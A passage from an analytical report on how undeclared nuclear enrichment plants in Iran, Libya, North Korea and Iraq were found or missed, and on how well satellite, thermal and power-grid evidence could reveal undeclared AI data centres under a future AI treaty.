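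Porter's most ambitious argument is that Iran wanted foreign agencies to see the site. He says that after the NCRI's 2005 press conference, Iran knew these agencies would watch the tunnels, and it moved the missile battery there to hold their attention. This, he argues, made American and Israeli planners doubt that they could find and destroy every nuclear site. He cites an Iranian newspaper that welcomed the announcement on the grounds that having many facilities is a good defence, and Roland Jacquard, a French security consultant who told *Time* that some analysts had suspected a decoy.

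Iran may have welcomed that uncertainty once the plant was public, but this does not show that it planned the discovery. It would have had reason to protect a valuable site with missiles whether or not it wanted the site found. Officials cited by the Guardian also said that the missile battery drew attention to the mountain before the digging did, whereas Porter says the battery arrived after surveillance had begun. Porter also treats it as clear that the tunnels had no nuclear purpose in 2005, which the Iranian archive now contradicts.

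Porter's argument about the letter of 21 September is stronger. US officials said that Iran disclosed the plant because it had learned that its secret was out. But in a Q&A that the US government issued the same day, its answer to why Iran had done so was "We do not know". The official explanation is a reasonable inference from the timing, but no published evidence confirms it.

### Cues, delays and the time left

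Natanz was probably found by combining information about purchases with images of a very large construction site. Lewis describes two enormous holes in the ground. The main plant was meant to hold about 50,000 centrifuges, whereas a hall of 1,000 would be almost impossible to pick out from the air. Fordow was much smaller, but its protection made it conspicuous. Panetta said that building into a mountain "raised question marks", and the missiles and Revolutionary Guard base added to the suspicion. No one reports that heat, electricity demand or uranium in the air revealed either plant.

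| | Natanz | Fordow |
|---|---|---|
| First construction | About 2000, by the NCRI's account | 2002 |
| Until US analysts took notice | A year or so | About four years, but within months of the work resuming |
| Until they were confident of its purpose | Unknown, but probably by mid-2002 | Six to seven years, or about two to three after the work resumed |
| Until the public knew | Two years | Seven years |
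| Time left before Iran planned to start | Ten months for the pilot plant | At least fifteen months |

How long Fordow took to detect depends on which construction is counted as the start. Detection took four years from the first tunnels, but it was quick if counted from when workers returned in 2006 or 2007, because the mountain was already under watch or came under watch soon afterwards. The time left between detection and operation also depends on the plant. Natanz's main plant would not receive centrifuges until 2005 at the earliest, and NTI's *Natanz Enrichment Complex* reports that operators first fed UF6 into it in February 2007, four and a half years after the press conference.

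Both plants were found before they could enrich uranium on any scale. That is a better result than their physical signatures would suggest, since an enrichment plant emits little when it runs. Construction explains much of the difference, because building a plant underground takes years, moves a lot of earth and involves many people and purchases. Exposure also does a government the most harm during those years, because it has spent the money and has not yet produced any enriched uranium.

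### Why governments waited

At the White House briefing, a reporter asked why nobody had exposed Fordow years earlier instead of letting Iran nearly finish it. The official replied that early on "a facility like this could have multiple uses", so the governments waited until the construction could only be for centrifuges. If they had exposed it in 2006, inspectors would have found a tunnel on a military base, and Iran could have called it an ammunition store and built the plant elsewhere.

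Another official said the administration had learned to present such intelligence "in a very credible fashion", presumably from the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003. Diplomacy also affected the timing. The new US president, Barack Obama, had offered Iran talks, and a western diplomat told the Guardian that revealing the plant would have looked like an attempt to wreck them. In the summer, US leaders asked for a finished briefing by the third week of September, shortly before talks due on 1 October, but Iran's letter reached the IAEA first.

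Less is on record about Natanz. Lewis suspects, from the sequence of events, that US officials told the IAEA when commercial satellite photographs would look most incriminating. He also thinks they said little in public to avoid revealing how they knew. They had good reason for silence if Tinner was supplying information about the Khan network's other customers.

Waiting to reveal Fordow was safe only while the intelligence agencies could be sure that no centrifuges were running inside the mountain. It also meant that the IAEA received their detailed evidence three days after Iran's own letter about the plant. But telling the IAEA earlier might not have led to an earlier inspection. Iran was not applying the Additional Protocol, so inspectors had no right to visit a site just because they had named it, and Iran could have refused a request to see the tunnel.

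## Plants found late, plants missed and false suspicions

Searchers found Iran's Natanz and Fordow plants before either could enrich much uranium, but the record elsewhere is worse. Libya spent six years buying centrifuges before anyone stopped a delivery. North Korea has enriched uranium for years in plants that no inspector has checked. In 1998 and 2002, the US government suspected secret nuclear work where there was none.

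### Libya, exposed through its supplier

Libya had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1980, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tajura, near Tripoli, but they did not discover its enrichment programme. Libya later told the agency that it had revived the programme in 1995. In 1997 it received 20 complete centrifuges, and parts for 200 more, from A. Q. Khan's network. It tested a cascade of nine machines, ordered 10,000 of the more advanced P-2 type, and obtained some UF6 and drawings for a nuclear weapon. At 5 SWU a year each, 10,000 P-2 machines could enrich enough uranium for about ten significant quantities a year.

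Libya's programme never installed more than a few dozen centrifuges, so it gave off nothing that an air sampler or a thermal camera could have picked up. American and British intelligence learned of it from inside the supply network. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy on its way from Dubai to Libya, and officials there removed containers of centrifuge parts. Libya had been in secret talks with both governments since March, and in December it renounced nuclear weapons and opened its sites. It also wanted sanctions lifted, so it is hard to say how much the seizure contributed to that decision.

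A presidential commission that reviewed American intelligence in 2005 found that analysts had correctly judged what Libya had bought, but had been less successful at judging what it could do with those purchases. Purchases can reveal a programme years before there is a plant to photograph, but they are weak evidence of how well the buyer can use the equipment. This evidence also depends on the state buying abroad. Khan's network was unusually exposed because it served several customers, so one informant could expose them all.

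### North Korea's centrifuge halls

North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in April 2009. In November 2010 it showed a modern centrifuge hall at Yongbyon to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, and two Stanford colleagues. Their hosts said that the plant made reactor fuel and held 2,000 machines in six cascades, with a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year. That capacity is enough to make about one and a half significant quantities of highly enriched uranium a year.

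The hall was inside a former fuel fabrication building that inspectors had known well and satellites often photographed. Workers had fitted it out in about a year and a half. Hecker doubted that anyone could do this without practising elsewhere first, so the hall was also evidence of an older plant that nobody had publicly identified.

The best candidate for a long-hidden enrichment plant is a large building at Kangson, just outside Pyongyang, which dates from the early 2000s. In 2018 press reports and independent analysts said it was an enrichment plant that American intelligence had watched for years. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, argued in 2020 that it more probably made centrifuge parts, because it lacked features he expected of an enrichment plant. Analysts could not tell from satellite images which it was. In September 2024 North Korean media published photographs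 of Kim Jong Un among rows of centrifuges, and the IAEA found them consistent with the building at Kangson. If the building enriched uranium from the start, it ran for about fifteen years before the public heard of it.

The IAEA has since become quicker at identifying new halls. By April 2026 it was watching a new building at Yongbyon because the exterior resembled Kangson's, according to BusinessWorld's *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity* (2026). In June state media published photographs of Kim visiting a new plant. The agency compared them with satellite images of the construction and concluded that the building was Yongbyon's second enrichment plant, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*. The photographs show cascades on both floors of the building, which has room for up to 28. The agency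 also saw signs that an annex at Kangson, built in 2024, had begun operating in January.

Financial News (2026) reports that the IAEA could not confirm how many centrifuges each cascade contains, how well they perform or how much they run. If the new cascades were the same size as those of 2010 and used the same machines, 28 of them would supply about 37,000 SWU a year, enough for seven significant quantities. The real figure could be far lower if the hall is partly empty or often idle, or higher if the machines are better.

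Construction has not slowed since. Workers began another extension to the original Yongbyon plant in mid-September 2026 and finished its exterior by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). The newspaper also reports a third suspected site at Kusong. South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that the North was operating four enrichment plants, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, named only Yongbyon and Kangson in his September statement.

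Much of this knowledge depends on what the North Korean government chooses to show. It wants recognition as a nuclear power, so it has a reason to display its plants and perhaps to exaggerate them, but no reason to display all of them.

### Empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had found a huge underground project at Kumchang-ri, north-west of Yongbyon. Satellite images showed thousands of workers digging. Analysts suspected that North Korea was hiding a reactor or a reprocessing plant there, in breach of a 1994 agreement to freeze its plutonium programme.

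The suspicion was reasonable because North Korea had already lied about its plutonium and had the engineers and a motive. But, as at Fordow, images of the digging could not show its purpose, and North Korea puts many military installations underground.

North Korea let an American team visit in May 1999, after months of talks in which Washington also promised more food aid. The team found miles of empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained no reactor or reprocessing plant, finished or under construction, and that its layout did not suit the type of reactor North Korea built. A second visit a year later found no change.

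Nine months passed between the newspaper reports and the visit, long enough to remove equipment. Changing the shape of the tunnels would have been much harder, so the finding about their layout was stronger evidence than the absence of machinery. The visit did not establish what North Korea had intended the tunnels for.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Their main evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuge rotors. The State Department's intelligence bureau and centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy disagreed. The tube walls were about three times too thick for a good rotor, and the tubes' dimensions matched those of an artillery rocket Iraq already made. The other prominent claim was that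 Iraq had sought uranium from Niger.

IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that they had made 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He said the tubes were probably for rockets and the documents behind the Niger claim were not authentic. Agency staff had exposed the forgery quickly, partly by checking names and dates on the letters.

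The United States and its allies invaded Iraq two weeks later. Vice-President Dick Cheney had dismissed ElBaradei's findings and pointed out that the agency had missed Iraq's programme before. After the war, an American-led search team, the Iraq Survey Group, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

The inspections worked and took about three months, but they did not change the decision because governments gave the earlier failure more weight than the new evidence. Missing a plant can therefore lead to a false alarm later, because analysts who have underestimated a government once are likely to assume the worst about ambiguous purchases the next time.

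### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

In Iran, inspectors know where nearly all the important plants are but cannot enter them. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Inspectors regained some access for a while. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on inspection procedures, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November after the agency's Board of Governors passed a resolution. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited all 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 strikes had spared, except for a power plant in early construction. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped. According to the IAEA's June report to the Board, *Implementation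 of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors had since entered only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

Diplomacy has not reopened the other sites. Grossi said in June that an interim deal between the United States and Iran required access for inspectors, but Tehran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

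Iran declared an enrichment plant near Isfahan on 12 June 2025, the day the Board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement. The agency asked for immediate access and Iran agreed, but the bombing began the next day, before inspectors could visit. In February 2026 Iran said that the plant had been attacked. The agency offered to start by examining the design in an office in Tehran if inspectors could not reach the site, but Iran has not arranged that either.

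Diplomats believe the Iranian enrichment plant is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, although a senior diplomat told Reuters that its location was still unknown, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). If Iran had still been applying modified Code 3.1, a reporting rule it abandoned in February 2021, it would have had to report the plant when it decided to build it.

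Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says the agency cannot demand inspections while it refuses to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). The argument is self-serving, but Iran has some reason to be reluctant. Israel began bombing the day after Iran declared the Isfahan plant, and a government that expects more strikes has little incentive to reveal where its plants are. Attacks on declared sites may make other governments less willing to declare theirs.

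### What the loss of access does to detection

The agency's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium, for 13 June 2025, includes 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. They were meant to check such material often enough to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Grossi said inspectors had been unable to track the material for about 18 months, and that he could not say where it was.

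A missing stock of this kind makes a secret enrichment plant much harder to find, because most of the enrichment work is already done. The separative work formula gives a requirement of about 43 kg of the 60% material and 85 SWU for one significant quantity at 90%, if operators leave 5% uranium-235 in the tails. Starting from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. The declared stock would supply about ten significant quantities, and a plant to process it could be a small fraction of the size of plants whose heat and electricity demand were already hard to detect.

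Satellite images are a poor substitute for inspections. In early 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, and activity at Natanz and Fordow. It could not confirm the purpose of any of this without going in. The vehicles might have been clearing rubble, sealing the tunnels or moving cylinders.

Even full access would not restore all the knowledge inspectors have lost. If they returned and found 400 of the 440.9 kg, they would have to decide whether the rest was under rubble, had leaked from broken cylinders or had gone to a hidden plant. The missing 41 kg would be nearly enough feed to produce one significant quantity. Iran would also have to apply the Additional Protocol again before inspectors could look beyond the declared sites.

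### Why one alarm means so little

In the earlier example of 1,000 buildings, a building flagged by a test with a 90% detection probability and a 1% false alarm rate had about a one in twelve chance of being the plant. If a country has 10,000 candidate buildings and still only one plant, the same test wrongly flags about 100 buildings, and the chance falls below 1%.

A second test, applied only to the flagged buildings, helps enormously if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. Each alarm multiplies the odds that a building is the plant by the detection probability divided by the false alarm rate, which here is 90. After *k* alarms in a row,

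$$\text{odds} = \frac{1}{9{,}999}\times\left(\frac{0.90}{0.01}\right)^{k}$$

In the last column of the table, the tests are no longer assumed to be independent. Instead, each test after the first is assumed to have a one-in-five chance of repeating the previous test's result, and otherwise to assess the building independently.

| Alarms in a row | Chance that the plant is still on the list | Innocent buildings on the list, if tests are independent | Chance that a listed building is the plant, if tests are independent | The same chance, if one verdict in five is a repeat |
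|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 81% | 1 | 45% | 4% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.01 | 99% | 15% |

Even if very few buildings on a list are secret plants, one that sets off three independent tests is almost certainly a real one. However, there is a 27% chance that at least one test misses the real plant and it is dropped from the list. If the tests overlap even modestly, a building that sets off all three is still probably a false alarm. A third test that always gave the same result as the second would add almost nothing.

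The result also depends on how likely a secret plant was before the search. If the country has none, every flagged building is a false alarm, however many tests it fails. A search that finds nothing is only partly reassuring. If analysts had put the chance of a secret plant at 10%, and no building failed all three tests, they should lower it to about 3%.

### Why sources agree with each other

Intelligence reports, images and measurements seldom err independently, for several reasons.

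American analysts received several reports of a supposed uranium deal between Iraq and Niger. This made the deal look better supported, but the reports came from one foreign service and relied on the same forged papers. Outsiders find it hard to spot when reports share a source because intelligence services protect their sources, sometimes from each other. The same doubt applies to the Iranian exiles' information about Natanz, which may have come from the American analysts whose findings it seemed to confirm.

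Different signatures can also share an innocent cause. Nearly all the electricity a building uses ends up as heat, so a server room that sets off a test for power demand will probably set off a thermal test too. At Kumchang-ri, an ordinary military project would have produced the workforce, tunnelling and secrecy just as naturally as a hidden reactor would, so an analyst who treated them as three independent pieces of evidence for a reactor would have overstated the case.

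Suspicion makes the sources less independent, because agencies point satellites and recruit informants where they already suspect something, and read the results with that suspicion in mind. In Iraq, the belief that the nuclear programme was returning led analysts to see the tubes as centrifuge rotors, which strengthened the belief. Concealment makes different methods more likely to miss the same plant, since a government that hides a plant well from one method will have tried to hide it from others.

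An on-site inspection comes closest to an independent test because its errors have different causes. A swipe sample from an empty tunnel will show no uranium, even if many analysts expect some. Inspectors corrected both false alarms described here, but they could do so only because the governments let them in.

### Counting the failures

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how well verification has worked under nuclear agreements that prevent the spread of weapons, limit American and Russian arsenals, or ban tests. He found no known major failure in the strongest widely used system for each kind of agreement. These systems had faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations and had detected all of them. For preventing the spread of weapons, the strongest system is a comprehensive safeguards agreement with an Additional Protocol.

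The weaker system, without the protocol, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared plants. Baker adds, correctly, that the weapons programmes behind those plants were all exposed in other ways or abandoned before they produced a weapon. But exposure does not always stop a programme. Inspectors caught North Korea's false plutonium declaration in 1992, and the country still went on to build the bomb.

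Baker's perfect score rests on very few cases. If a system has caught three violations out of three, its true detection probability could still be as low as 37%, since a system with a 37% chance of catching each violation would catch all three about one time in twenty. The states that caused most concern have also mostly avoided the strongest safeguards, those under the Additional Protocol. Libya signed one only after giving up its programme, North Korea never had one, and Iran has applied its protocol only for limited periods. Baker's assessment draws mainly on reports from the IAEA and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the IAEA's reports cannot include plants the agency never learned about.

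This last problem affects any such review, since attempts usually enter the record because someone detected them. Even if searchers detected every known attempt, they might have found nine in ten of all plants or only half. If six plants are known, the total might be seven or twelve.

When a government chooses to reveal a secret plant, checking whether outsiders had already found it gives a rough measure of how well detection works. North Korea has revealed three centrifuge halls. Nobody had publicly identified the one it showed Hecker in 2010, but analysts had publicly named Kangson six years before the photographs, and the IAEA had flagged the second Yongbyon plant a few months before Kim's visit. Outsiders had therefore found two of the three, but so few cases are compatible with almost any detection rate between about 10% and 99%. All three are also in one of the most closely watched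 countries in the world, and classified intelligence may have been ahead of what was public in 2010.

### Whether hiding is getting easier

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that the record so far may be a poor guide to the future because technology is changing both concealment and detection. The aids to concealment they list are 3D printing of centrifuge rotors, cheap simulation, and AI models that could replace some of the expertise a programme must now recruit. The aids to detection are frequent commercial satellite images, thermal sensors, and software that searches images and trade records for anomalies.

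They expect the two sides to improve in different ways. Commercial demand continuously improves AI models and machine tools, whatever the effect on nuclear weapons. Governments and international bodies improve detection in jumps, usually after a crisis, as they did with the Additional Protocol. The exposure of Khan's network and Libya's purchases led to better analysis of trade data. Even good new detection tools can wait years for approval because of worries about sovereignty, commercial secrets and validation.

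To work through the consequences, Allison and Herzog define a Relative Advantage Index:

$$RAI(t) = P(t) - D(t)$$

Here *P* is a state's ability to evade detection and *D* is the world's ability to detect it, on an arbitrary scale. A negative index means that detection is ahead. They set *P* at 20 and *D* at 50 for the present, so the index starts at −30. *P* then follows an S-shaped curve, rising quickly at first and later levelling off, while *D* climbs in steps. They present the model as a way to organise the argument and do not claim that it predicts anything.

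That caution is necessary because the result depends mostly on the assumed ceiling for *P*. If *D* stays at 50 and *P* has an initial growth rate of 50% a year, *P* passes *D* in less than three years with a ceiling of 100, but never with a ceiling of 45. Nobody has measured either quantity, and the starting gap of 30 points in detection's favour looks generous given Kangson.

The argument is strongest for purchases. Foreign suppliers exposed Libya's programme and probably helped expose Natanz, and a state that could make rotors and bearings at home would leave less evidence of this kind. It is uncertain how soon AI will help states do that. Allison and Herzog cite Montgomery, who expects states to struggle to absorb new technologies into nuclear programmes, as they did with earlier ones. They reply that AI differs because ordinary businesses already use it, so most states will have people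 who can use it. But knowing how to use a chatbot is far from enough to make a rotor that survives at full speed, and failed attempts take time, use special materials and involve people who might talk.

AI changes the other traces less. Software can't reduce the krypton-85 in spent fuel. Centrifuge halls were already hard to see from outside, so better concealment would help their operators little. AI could help detection more, for example if software compared every new building with known enrichment halls, as the IAEA did at Yongbyon in 2026. That would produce more alarms, and inspectors would still need access to the buildings.

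## Visible and thermal signs of an AI data centre

Companies train advanced AI systems on thousands of specialised chips in data centres. A treaty limiting AI would probably limit these chips or their use. Undeclared data centres would pose the same problem for the treaty as undeclared plants do for the IAEA. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) therefore considers two kinds of violation, unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training.

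How small a site searchers would have to find depends on the terms of the treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, three of which limit the computing power of a cluster of chips. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. This widely used AI chip can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. One proposal would require monitoring of clusters of 16 or more H100s. Another would require a licence for clusters of about 50 H100-equivalents or more and prohibit clusters above about 5,000. The third would set both of those limits ten times higher.

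### What shows from outside

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and much of its power and cooling equipment stands outdoors. *Methodology*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans on or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. A data centre's power use is also unusual because the chips run day and night, while most commercial buildings use less power after hours.

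The table compares two clusters with a centrifuge plant that makes one significant quantity a year.

| | Centrifuge plant | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 30–200 kW | About 10 MW | About 100 kW |
| Space | About 500 m² | About 2,000 m² | A 12 m container |
| Heat per square metre of floor | 60–400 W | 5,000 W | About 3,500 W |
| Particles that show what it did | Uranium | None | None |

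The larger cluster draws 50 to 330 times as much power as the centrifuge plant and releases far more heat per square metre, so it should be much easier to find. The smaller cluster draws no more power than a centrifuge plant and takes up less space.

Confirming what a site was used for is harder for AI data centres than for nuclear plants. Uranium particles at the Kalaye workshop remained after the building was renovated and showed what had happened there. Chips leave no isotope or gas that proves what ran on them. If an operator removed them before inspectors arrived, the hall would still have its cables and cooling pipes, but these would suit many other kinds of computing.

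The 10 MW figure is somewhat low for 10,000 actual H100s. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, which implies about 12 MW for 10,000. The figure is too high for the same computing power in newer chips, because each generation does more work per watt.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

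Epoch AI's analysts count a site's cooling units in satellite images with pixels of 30 cm or less, which are sharp enough to show individual fans. They estimate the capacity of each unit from the number and diameter of its fans and the space it takes up, using a relationship they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. If a site has *n* units of capacity *c*, then

$$P_{IT} = \frac{n\,c}{k}, \qquad P_{total} = P_{IT} \times PUE$$

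*P<sub>IT</sub>* is the power of the computing equipment. The factor *k* allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. *PUE* (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's peak power divided by that of its computing equipment. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model gives them a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. Applying the industry's standard conversions to the water capacity stated in a permit document gives 212 MW. Since *k* lies between 1 and the power usage ratio, the building's computers would draw about 175 to 210 MW.

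Most estimates will not be this close. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Epoch AI's results came to between 77% and 118% of other available figures, but it had tuned its model partly on those figures, so the comparison is a weak test. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

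Converting power into computing capacity adds another error. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site holds 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or 1.2 kW each. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kW each, as newer chips arrive. The same power could support nearly three times as much computing, depending on the chips. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from the owner's known purchases, but searchers would not know the owner of a secret site.

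The database behind these estimates, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, has grown quickly since its release in November 2025. It covered 75 sites by August 2026, and by 3 December Epoch AI estimated that the sites in it held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%). Koopmanschap and Barten had quoted an earlier figure of 15%, counted in chips.

About half the world's AI computing was probably at sites the analysts had not catalogued, even though they had news reports, permits and company statements to work from and most owners had little reason to hide. The share they did catalogue is not a detection rate, because they concentrate on the largest sites and on the United States and have not tried to find everything.

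### Ajman and Memphis

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), examines how well satellite images show what happens at a data centre under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and a working one in Memphis, Tennessee.

Khazna, which is building the Ajman site, announced in October 2024 that work had begun on 20 halls with a total capacity of 100 MW. A free satellite image with 10 m pixels, taken the day before, already showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna might have meant something else by "steel structures", but it had also moved its target date from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026.

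The Memphis site is Colossus, where the AI company xAI runs about 200,000 chips. Its third substation looked about the same size as a neighbouring one that the local utility had labelled 150 MW, so the analyst inferred that it supplied another 150 MW. The utility's announcements broadly confirmed this. An estimate from the cooling equipment gave 200 to 500 MW for the whole site, and the published figure is 300 MW. Aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines on the site in spring 2025, when xAI's permits allowed 15, according to FAS. A satellite image from October showed 12.

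Analysts can therefore use images to check what an owner says about a known site. A treaty would need this, because declarations can be wrong about size or timing as well as location. In both cases, though, the analyst already knew the address. FAS judges ordinary satellite images poorly suited to "identifying data centers from scratch", because the buildings can be too generic and nearby substations may serve something else.

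Commercial images are also expensive, at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. One pass over a region of 10 million km², the size used earlier for the krypton search, would cost at least $150 million, and a search for construction would need repeated passes. Governments with their own satellites would not pay these prices, but they would still need to decide where to point the satellites.

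### Looking for unannounced sites

Epoch AI's searches show how much a rough location helps. After the *New York Times* reported Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, analysts searched images of the county, found a large area of cleared land and recognised the building design from an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres. So searching a small area can reveal sites that the searchers did not know about, at least where the owners make no effort to hide them.

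Software could extend such searches to larger areas. The researcher Joshua Clymer published an image classifier in 2025 that, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample. It missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

The sample is too small to establish a sharp threshold at 10 MW. Four misses out of four below 10 MW are compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 50%. The perfect score above 10 MW should be treated with the same caution as the perfect record that Baker found for nuclear agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis. They give no false alarm rate, which is the figure a search needs most because secret sites are rare.

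A classifier that looks for cooling equipment could miss at least one common design. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's AI chips, which together probably need more than 10 MW. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

A larger test, *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton et al., September 2026), ran seven image models on free satellite images of 18,756 infrastructure sites, with 10 m pixels. The best model reached an F1 score of 77.6% for data centres. F1 combines the share of real data centres that a model finds with the share of its data-centre labels that are correct. If the two shares are equal, the model missed more than a fifth of the data centres, and more than a fifth of its data-centre labels were wrong.

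That is good for such coarse images, but the task was much easier than a search. Each image was centred on a known site, and the model only had to choose the right category from a list that included airports, solar farms and sewage works but not warehouses or factories, which searchers would most need to tell apart from data centres. Substations, one of Epoch AI's three signs, scored no higher than 39%, partly because the models had to separate two similar kinds of substation and the labels were unreliable.

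### Heat seen from above

Thermal images could help identify data centres that look like warehouses, because the owner still has to get rid of the heat. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising. A 2,000 m² hall fills only a fifth of one Landsat 9 thermal pixel, but covers about 160 pixels in an image with a resolution of 3.5 m.

In December 2025 the satellite company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image at that resolution of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas. It shows which rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards were working and which were idle. The image was probably about two years old, although SatVu describes it as near-real-time. It probably came from the company's short-lived first satellite, since the second did not launch until 30 March 2026. The site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, whose machines do different calculations from AI chips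 but give off heat in much the same way.

Thermal images are better at showing whether a site is running than what it is for. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey in March 2026 of a 50 MW building in Vineland, New Jersey, which was supposed to have started up the previous October. The cooling units were in place on the roof, so an ordinary photograph would have suggested a finished data centre. But all of them were cold, which contradicted the reported start date. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, but anyone with a thermal camera could have checked the finding.

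Thermal detection also depends on where the heat goes. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider thermal detection of seabed data centres unlikely outside shallow, calm water. They expect construction and maintenance to be easier to see than the heat.

### From 100,000 chips to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten analyse how these signs fade as a site gets smaller. The table adds how long each cluster would take to perform 10²⁵ operations if its chips sustained a third of their peak speed. One of the proposals would ban training runs above that size.

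| H100-equivalents | Power | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Cooling | Physical detection if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | 2 days | Large arrays of towers or chillers | Likely |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2½ weeks | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly likely |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 6 months | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
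| 100 | 100 kW | 5 years | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Infeasible |

Cooling towers could help reveal an AI data centre because they are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 m² have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings, so a row of towers beside a 2,000 m² hall is unusual. But 3% of even a million buildings is 30,000, so looking for towers alone would leave a long list. It would have to be narrowed by the towers' size and number, since most small buildings have only a compact unit on the roof.

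A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no cooling towers. It needs chillers of a kind that serves 19% of American commercial floor space. A cluster of 100 fits in a container and would use air-conditioning units like those that 43% of commercial buildings have. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, but they too can photograph only the outside of the building, and a government can bar them from its airspace.

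A steady load of 10 MW stands out in a power company's records but does not identify an AI data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, which is probably too low because it leaves out many company-owned and Chinese sites. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, averaging 75 MW each. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. A cluster drawing 100 kW would be hidden among millions of shops, cold stores and telephone exchanges.

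Searchers would also need the power company to share its records, which a government running a secret site could prevent. A site that generated its own electricity would not appear in those records.

Combining images with electricity records would improve the chance of finding a secret site more than it would shorten the list of innocent ones. A building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusually large load, so one method can find a site that the other misses. But many innocent sites, including bitcoin mines, raise false alarms in both. Koopmanschap and Barten are therefore partly right to argue that the two sources are independent and that using both narrows the list more than using either alone.

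All of this assumes that the owner does not try to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if owners did, nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be difficult to hide. They say this is the least certain part of their analysis. Intelligence agencies may also be able to find smaller sites than published research suggests.

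### Telling AI from other computing
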